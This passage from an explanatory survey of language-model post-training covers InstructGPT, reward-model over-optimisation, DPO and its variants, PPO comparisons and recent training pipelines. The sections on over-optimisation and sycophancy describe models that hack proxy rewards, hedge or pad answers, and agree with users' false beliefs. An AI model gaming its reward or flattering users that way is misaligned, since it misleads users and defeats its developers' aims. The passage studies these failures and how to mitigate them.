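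Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model in 73% of comparisons, which is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning improved on imitation.

The researchers also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt to make it follow instructions. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good prompts, and they kept the one with the highest reward-model score. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71% of the time. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training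 data had similar preferences.

The size of the alignment tax varied from one benchmark to another. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with four or 15 worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
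| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The losses were not consistently worst in few-shot tests, although Ouyang and colleagues describe them that way. On DROP, when the prompt contained examples, SFT did not lower the score, and reinforcement learning with PPO lowered it by eight points. Without examples, SFT lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8, and PPO lowered it only to 13.1.

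Adding a term for pretraining text to the objective restored most of the few-shot scores and had little effect on labellers' preferences, though the DROP score without examples stayed at 15.2. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a β of 2, 100 times the default, did not recover the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty measures distance only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which provide little information about how the model translates French.

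### When more reward makes answers worse

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce outputs that score well but are worse by human standards. Researchers call this decline in real quality over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It may be why InstructGPT, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging.

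Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

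The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more responses than that makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

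Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy models were hardly better than chance. Gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

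One sample prompt in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling selected the right answer, a sponge. Best-of-100 selected a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower gold score. With 30,000 samples, the selected answer was a pothole, which the gold model also scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model makes errors too, and the experiment measures only the gap between one reward model and another.

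Random error explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, a response with a proxy score 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. Such noise can't make true quality fall as the proxy score rises, however. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model should delay the decline.

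*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits overoptimization in methods such as DPO, which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's preferences instead of the gold score.

How much extra data helps was unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treated the problem as picking the best of many random draws. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the gain over the starting policy is at most

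s √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With s = 1, p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the limit is about 3.3, and increasing K beyond 5.3 can't raise it. With one million comparisons, the limit is still only 4.5. The formula also implies that developers should increase K with the logarithm of the amount of data.

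To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, while log M without the square root explained 99.0% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The evidence is therefore much stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts and the largest 1,000, and some of the benefit of larger datasets may come from more varied prompts. The experiment used best-of-N and a simulated KL-regularised optimum, without training a policy or using human labels.

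### Sycophancy

More data doesn't help when the labellers themselves prefer the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean agreement with a user's false belief. Sycophancy often increases after RLHF, and they derive the conditions under which it must increase.

Suppose a user writes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the starting policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Suppose labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one in 62% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 in favour of agreement. At β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 41% of the time. At β = 0.25, it agrees 75% of the time, more often than the labellers chose agreement. Optimisation has amplified a modest bias, even though the reward model represents the labellers' preferences accurately.

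In practice, rewards vary within each group of responses. Agreement then increases exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the starting policy's agreeing responses than among its correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, this means comparing the two average rewards, but when it is strong, a few responses with extreme rewards can determine whether agreement rises or falls. The size of the change also depends on how uncertain the starting policy is. If it almost never agrees with the false belief, there is little agreement to amplify.

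Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. For each of several thousand prompts containing a user's mistaken belief or an unwarranted challenge, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling from a separate model made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version it started from.

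The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect an encouraging tone. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models.

As a remedy, the researchers propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the muscle example, subtracting 0.49 returns the rate of agreement to its original 30%. They prove that the best such penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy with the smallest possible change to the RLHF solution, measured by KL divergence, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty would need an automatic detector of agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

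## Can a model learn from comparisons without reinforcement learning?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a language model to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it from the KL-regularised objective of RLHF in *Direct Preference Optimization* and presented it as a simpler way to optimise that objective. In most controlled comparisons since then, reinforcement learning has performed better, though by widely varying margins.

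### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues worked in the other direction. For a starting policy π₀, the optimal policy π* for a reward r satisfies

r(x,y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, which means that a policy can double as a reward model. Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula:

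P(A preferred to B) = σ( β ln( π*(A|x)/π₀(A|x) ) − β ln( π*(B|x)/π₀(B|x) ) )

Now replace π* with the policy in training, π, and take the negative log probability of the labeller's choice. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with β ln(π/π₀), the implicit reward, in place of a separate network's score. The quantity inside σ is the margin. Each training step pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight proportional to σ(−margin). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when π = π₀, and falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly by a large margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

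### Why preferred responses can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log probability. With β = 0.1:

| Change in ln π(y⁺) | Change in ln π(y⁻) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the last one the preferred response has dropped to 37% of its original probability. Several research groups have seen both responses lose probability in practice as the DPO loss improves. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which applies preference methods to speech, points out the same property of the loss.

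The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair. In a toy example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), a model can write a detailed, a medium or a brief summary, each with probability 1/3. It has one adjustable parameter, for detail, and raising it multiplies the odds of detailed against medium and of medium against brief by the same factor. Labellers compare only medium and brief summaries, and prefer medium. If training on this preference multiplies both odds by e, the probabilities become 0.67 for detailed, 0.24 for medium and 0.09 for brief. The medium summary becomes less likely even though labellers preferred it, because the detailed summary, which they never compared, gains probability.

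If people would like the detailed summary even better, the model has extrapolated correctly, and Song and colleagues argue that DPO can improve on its training data in this way. But probability can also move to much worse responses. When *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) used preference pairs to train a model to refuse unsafe requests, probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied.

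### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses overfitting to unanimous preferences. If labellers always choose A over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and B's probability heads to zero however large β is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that dropping the learned reward model also removes a source of regularisation. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

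( ln( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − ln( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when the difference between the log ratios is 5, and rises again beyond that. Because the loss depends on a difference, both responses can still lose probability, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO does not hold individual probabilities near their starting values. Zero loss also does not guarantee that the model ranks the preferred response higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a starting model can favour the rejected response too strongly for the fixed target to reverse the order. If the rejected response's log probability starts 6 higher than the preferred response's, a shift of 5 leaves it 1 higher.

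Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses instead of pairs. Someone marks each response as good or bad, for example by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat service. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes KTO's loss as a measure of utility based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the starting model from the loss. It scores a response by its average log probability per token and requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin, as *InSPO* (2025) summarises. DPO instead sums log ratios over tokens, so a long response can gain a large implicit reward from small changes per token. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, attributes SimPO's results to the length correction, the target margin and independence from a starting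 model that may be poorly calibrated. However, nothing in SimPO's loss explicitly keeps the policy close to the starting model.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) tests a correction designed to preserve the preferred response's probability. On Mistral-7B, the correction raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but SimPO scored 36.4 with or without it. Most of DPO's gap came from multiple-choice tests on which the uncorrected model did about as well as guessing, although it scored normally on school mathematics. Plain DPO did not collapse this way on a second base model, so the 12-point gain probably reflects one bad training run more than a typical benefit.

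### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optima under these assumptions:

- Both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, the same comparisons, the same starting policy and the same β.
- The reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same set of rewards.
- The policy network can represent the optimal policy.
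- Training reaches the exact optimum in both cases.

Real networks can't represent every policy, and DPO can lower the average reward as a result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts by giving each response a probability of 1/3. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, so DPO matches the reward gap between those two, which at β = 1 means setting θ close to 1. The probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.85 because raising the first response's probability necessarily lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead.

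DPO goes wrong in this example because of which pairs the labellers happened to see, even though the labels are perfectly reliable and there can be any number of them. A model with billions of weights is much more flexible than one with a single parameter, but it also has far more possible responses to fit. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to absorb the mismatch, and report that it matched held-out preferences better than DPO did.

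*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds another condition, that the optimal policy must favour the response people prefer. It may not do so if the starting policy strongly favours the other response. Suppose the better response has a reward 1 higher, β is 0.5, and the starting policy favours the worse response by 20 to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by e², about 7.4, so it still favours the worse one by about 2.7 to 1.

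This can happen when the starting model is poor, but Yang and colleagues overstate it as a difference between DPO and RLHF. RLHF's optimum has the same fault, as they acknowledge, and the DPO derivation holds whichever response the starting model favours. With enough Bradley–Terry labels for this pair, the DPO loss is lowest at the same odds as RLHF's optimum. Their result does show that the DPO loss can fall without the model coming to favour the preferred responses.

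### When the data miss what the policy will say

The theorem allows a set of optima, and a fixed dataset may do little to narrow it down. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The starting policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The dataset has only one comparison, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss then depends on the ratio of B's probability to A's and is lowest whenever B's probability is zero. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF could not produce that policy, because giving C any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

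The example is extreme, since a real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but the underlying problem is more general. RLHF estimates its KL penalty on responses drawn from the current policy, so it penalizes a response that becomes too common even if that response appears in no comparison. DPO restrains the policy only on the responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs a starting policy that gives reasonable probability to every response any policy might produce. RLHF needs this only for responses from policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting policy, provided its reward model's scores are bounded.

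They tested a partial remedy, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On Reddit post summarisation, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence from the starting policy fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on this task. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adds PPO's clipping and a KL penalty to the DPO and KTO losses, aiming to let developers train on the same comparisons for several passes without instability.

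### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader test. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets of up to about 61,000 comparisons. PPO's reward models learned from exactly the same comparisons as DPO. The averages cover 11 benchmarks in six categories:

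| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

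PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Its advantage in coding was consistent. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods lowered the model's safety score well below its initial 91.8. PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method, as the best and worst datasets differed by 6.3 points under DPO. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53 to 58, but raised its overall average by only 0.6 points.

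Xu and colleagues found larger differences. In a test of Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO, but none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments. The score of zero suggests that DPO training broke down altogether, so it is weak evidence of how a working DPO run would compare with PPO.

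PPO needed careful tuning too. On the introductory problems in APPS, another coding benchmark, Xu and colleagues' basic PPO set-up cut the model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A comparison with poorly tuned PPO could therefore have favoured DPO. The coding rewards came from running tests rather than from human preferences.

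*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that PPO takes four to eight times as much compute as the direct methods. It recommends SimPO as a default for developers with moderate computing budgets and reasonable data, and PPO when the comparisons cover too little of the range of responses the model might produce.

### Iterative DPO

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and refresh the data. In iterative DPO, the current model generates new responses, a reward model or another judge picks the better ones, DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. This keeps the responses close to on-policy, but it is more complex than ordinary DPO because it brings back sampling and usually a reward model.

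Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They began with a Llama-2-7B model trained on general instructions. Its answers were safe 41.6% of the time, and DPO on the existing comparisons raised this only to 55.4%. When they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO, which brought it closer to the comparison data, the rate rose to 71.8%. Iterative DPO from that second model reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. But its answers were much less helpful than PPO's, and remained so after four rounds.

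On the HH-RLHF dialogues, iterative DPO came closer to PPO than ordinary DPO did, winning 28% of comparisons with PPO, losing 36% and tying the rest. It did not help with code. On the introductory APPS problems, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% after iterative DPO, below its SFT score of 38.6%, even though the tests used to label the pairs were almost perfectly accurate.

Weighted preference optimisation uses fewer resources. It reuses old comparisons but weights each pair according to the current policy. The loss still depends on the same relative margin.

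### Why can a separate reward model help?

Swamy and colleagues found that sampling new responses and scoring them with a reward model trained on a set of comparisons improved results considerably. It did so even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and the sampling and scoring add no human judgement.

They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both offline and online training so that only the data differed. Offline training used the human comparisons directly. For online training, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, across a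 range of dataset sizes. It even improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO on those comparisons.

Several explanations for the advantage of online training did not hold up well. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Online training also improved on offline DPO when all the comparisons came from one SFT model, so its advantage does not seem to depend on reward models benefiting more than policies from varied data. Swamy and colleagues did find that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards, but that difference also needs explaining.

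One proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A judge can check whether the finished text has the main points, but a writer has to know, at every word, which continuations will lead to a good summary. DPO's implicit reward has to encode all of the writer's knowledge. Training a reward model finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but don't correspond to any simple rule.

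This explanation predicts that the advantage of online training should vanish when judging a text is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When the summaries were only two words long, online training gained about one percentage point at most. It gained nothing when the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, since a model that has the reference text to judge against could also output it. The results fit the explanation, though a two-word summary also leaves less room for any method to improve. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

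A separate reward model can also limit performance. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model is accurate but the policy network is too limited to represent the optimum, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy network can represent the optimum but the reward model is too limited to be accurate. They tested this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with an existing safety model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model. They suggest that a weak reward model, built from GPT-2 Large, also explains one of DPO's early wins over PPO.

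Limited data favours RLHF over DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order k ln(d)/n, while DPO has an error of order d/n. Ignoring constants, if 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the error is about 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO. DPO loses the advantage of sparsity because its implicit reward mixes the few relevant features with the starting model's predictions about the rest of the response. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models also learned the preferences more accurately than DPO did, particularly when data were scarce.

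## How do developers combine the methods today?

Many developers combine SFT with reinforcement learning, and some add a DPO stage. SFT usually comes first because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model already sometimes produces.

### Why start with demonstrations?

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training draws eight responses per prompt. The chance that at least one response is correct is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. Otherwise, all eight score zero and the prompt has no effect on GRPO training. If SFT on worked solutions raises the success rate to 10%, the chance of at least one correct response rises to 57%. Problems can also be too easy. At a success rate of 99%, all eight responses are correct 92% of the time, and the prompt again has no effect.

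Developers can skip SFT with some base models that are already good enough. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base version of its 671-billion-parameter V3 model using only GRPO and automatic checks. The researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored, so they rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek sampled answers in groups of 16, so a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time would have at least one correct answer in about 93% of groups.

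R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-domain questions, which its rewards didn't cover.

### DeepSeek-R1's four stages

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, using the following sequence:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the results easier to read.
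3. Rejection sampling and a second round of SFT, which added tasks such as writing.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

In the last stage, automatic checks still supplied the rewards for reasoning, and two reward models scored everything else. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. The safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

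DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason. Training with the automatic checks ran for far longer, including more than 10,000 steps for R1-Zero.

### Olmo 3, a fully open pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate models for every stage of Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe three stages of post-training for the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering:

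- SFT used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning mostly written by other models, including DeepSeek-R1.
- DPO used 200,000 pairs. The preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Nobody compared the two responses, because the researchers relied on the gap in ability between the models.
- Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked mathematics, code and compliance with precise instructions, while Qwen3 32B graded chat responses from 0 to 1. The algorithm was a form of GRPO with no KL penalty.

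These are scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. The last column comes from Olmo 3.1, for which the researchers continued the same reinforcement learning run:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
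| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

DPO raised the score on open-ended requests by 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning later removed the whole gain, even though a judge graded chat responses throughout. Reinforcement learning helped most with precise instructions, which a program can check. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the chat score did not fall during reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of tasks, since training on precise instructions alone had lowered the score.

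Rejected responses can also add a lot at the DPO stage. When the researchers took a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and ran more SFT on the preferred responses, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead ran DPO on the same responses, with the weak model's responses as the rejected ones, the average rose from 70.3 to 72.9. They suspect that the preferred responses were no better than those the model had already learned to imitate, so only the contrast with the rejected responses was useful.

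Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate its own training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, generating responses took about five times as much computation as updating the weights.

### What the 2026 model reports disclose

Developers apply these methods in different orders. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's predecessor, but *Represented but misread* (2026) lists reinforcement learning before DPO for Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, with a final alignment stage after both. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports alternating between SFT and reinforcement learning, because long reinforcement learning runs became unstable with the developers' high learning rate and data from earlier versions of the policy. After a round of SFT, the developers averaged the model's weights with those from before the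 round, to add new abilities without losing those gained through reinforcement learning.

Several 2026 pipelines add on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes the responses and a stronger teacher supplies a target for each token. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) calls it a core post-training technique. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then GRPO, and distilling more than ten of them into a single model. This replaced the stage in which the previous version, V3.2, learned from a mixture of rewards all at once. *Motif 3* (2026) describes similarly distilling seven specialists into a general SFT model, with no reward for correct answers during distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) instead puts distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning.

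This makes it harder to tell which method produced a model's behaviour. In DeepSeek-V4, reinforcement learning shapes the specialist models, and the final model learns their behaviour by matching their token probabilities.

The training signals have changed too. *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists reward models, automatic checks, success at multi-step tasks and RLHF. DeepSeek-V4 no longer uses a conventional reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy grades its own answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its grading alongside its answering. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and gives highly robust scores. However, a model that grades its own work may overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make, and human labels are the obvious way to catch them.

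Anthropic trains its models on broader written principles. In January 2026, it published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explanations could help a model handle situations that no rule covers, but they also leave more to the model's interpretation.

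### Does a better SFT score mean a better final model?

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) found that it can be a mistake to start reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best score on the target task. One of their tasks is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test.

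With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. The researchers started PPO from many checkpoints, but it recovered some of the lost accuracy only from those where the model was right roughly 40% to 80% of the time under the training rule. They attribute this to PPO learning poorly when nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Even from those checkpoints, PPO rarely beat the early SFT peak.

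Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning:

| Checkpoint | Mathematics and reasoning | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, best on the other benchmarks | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| End of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 54.6 |

The comparison somewhat favours early SFT, because the researchers found the peak from the out-of-distribution scores. A developer without such a test would have trouble finding the peak, because the loss on ordinary test problems kept falling after it.

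Many problems have more than one solution, which may partly explain the recovery. The cards 2, 3, 4 and 10 make 24 as 3 × 10 − 2 − 4 or as 10 + 2 + 3 × 4. If the demonstration contains only the first formula, SFT makes the second less likely, while an automatic check rewards both.

Olmo 3 provides another test of the starting point. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model both with and without DPO first, and averaged ten benchmarks:

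| Stages | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then RL | 72.7 | 74.1 |

Here the better starting model also finished ahead on average, but individual benchmarks were less predictable. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the DPO model was 0.4 points behind the SFT model before reinforcement learning and 3.6 points ahead afterward. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The DPO model could also solve more AIME problems when allowed up to 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward. When choosing a checkpoint, the share of problems solved within many attempts may therefore be a more useful measure than accuracy on one attempt.

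### Turning demonstrations into rewards

SFT data can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) had a model write eight responses to each prompt and rewarded each one for its similarity in meaning to the demonstrated response. They measured similarity by using an embedding model to convert both texts into lists of numbers, then taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. A response can therefore earn a high reward without using the same words as the demonstration.

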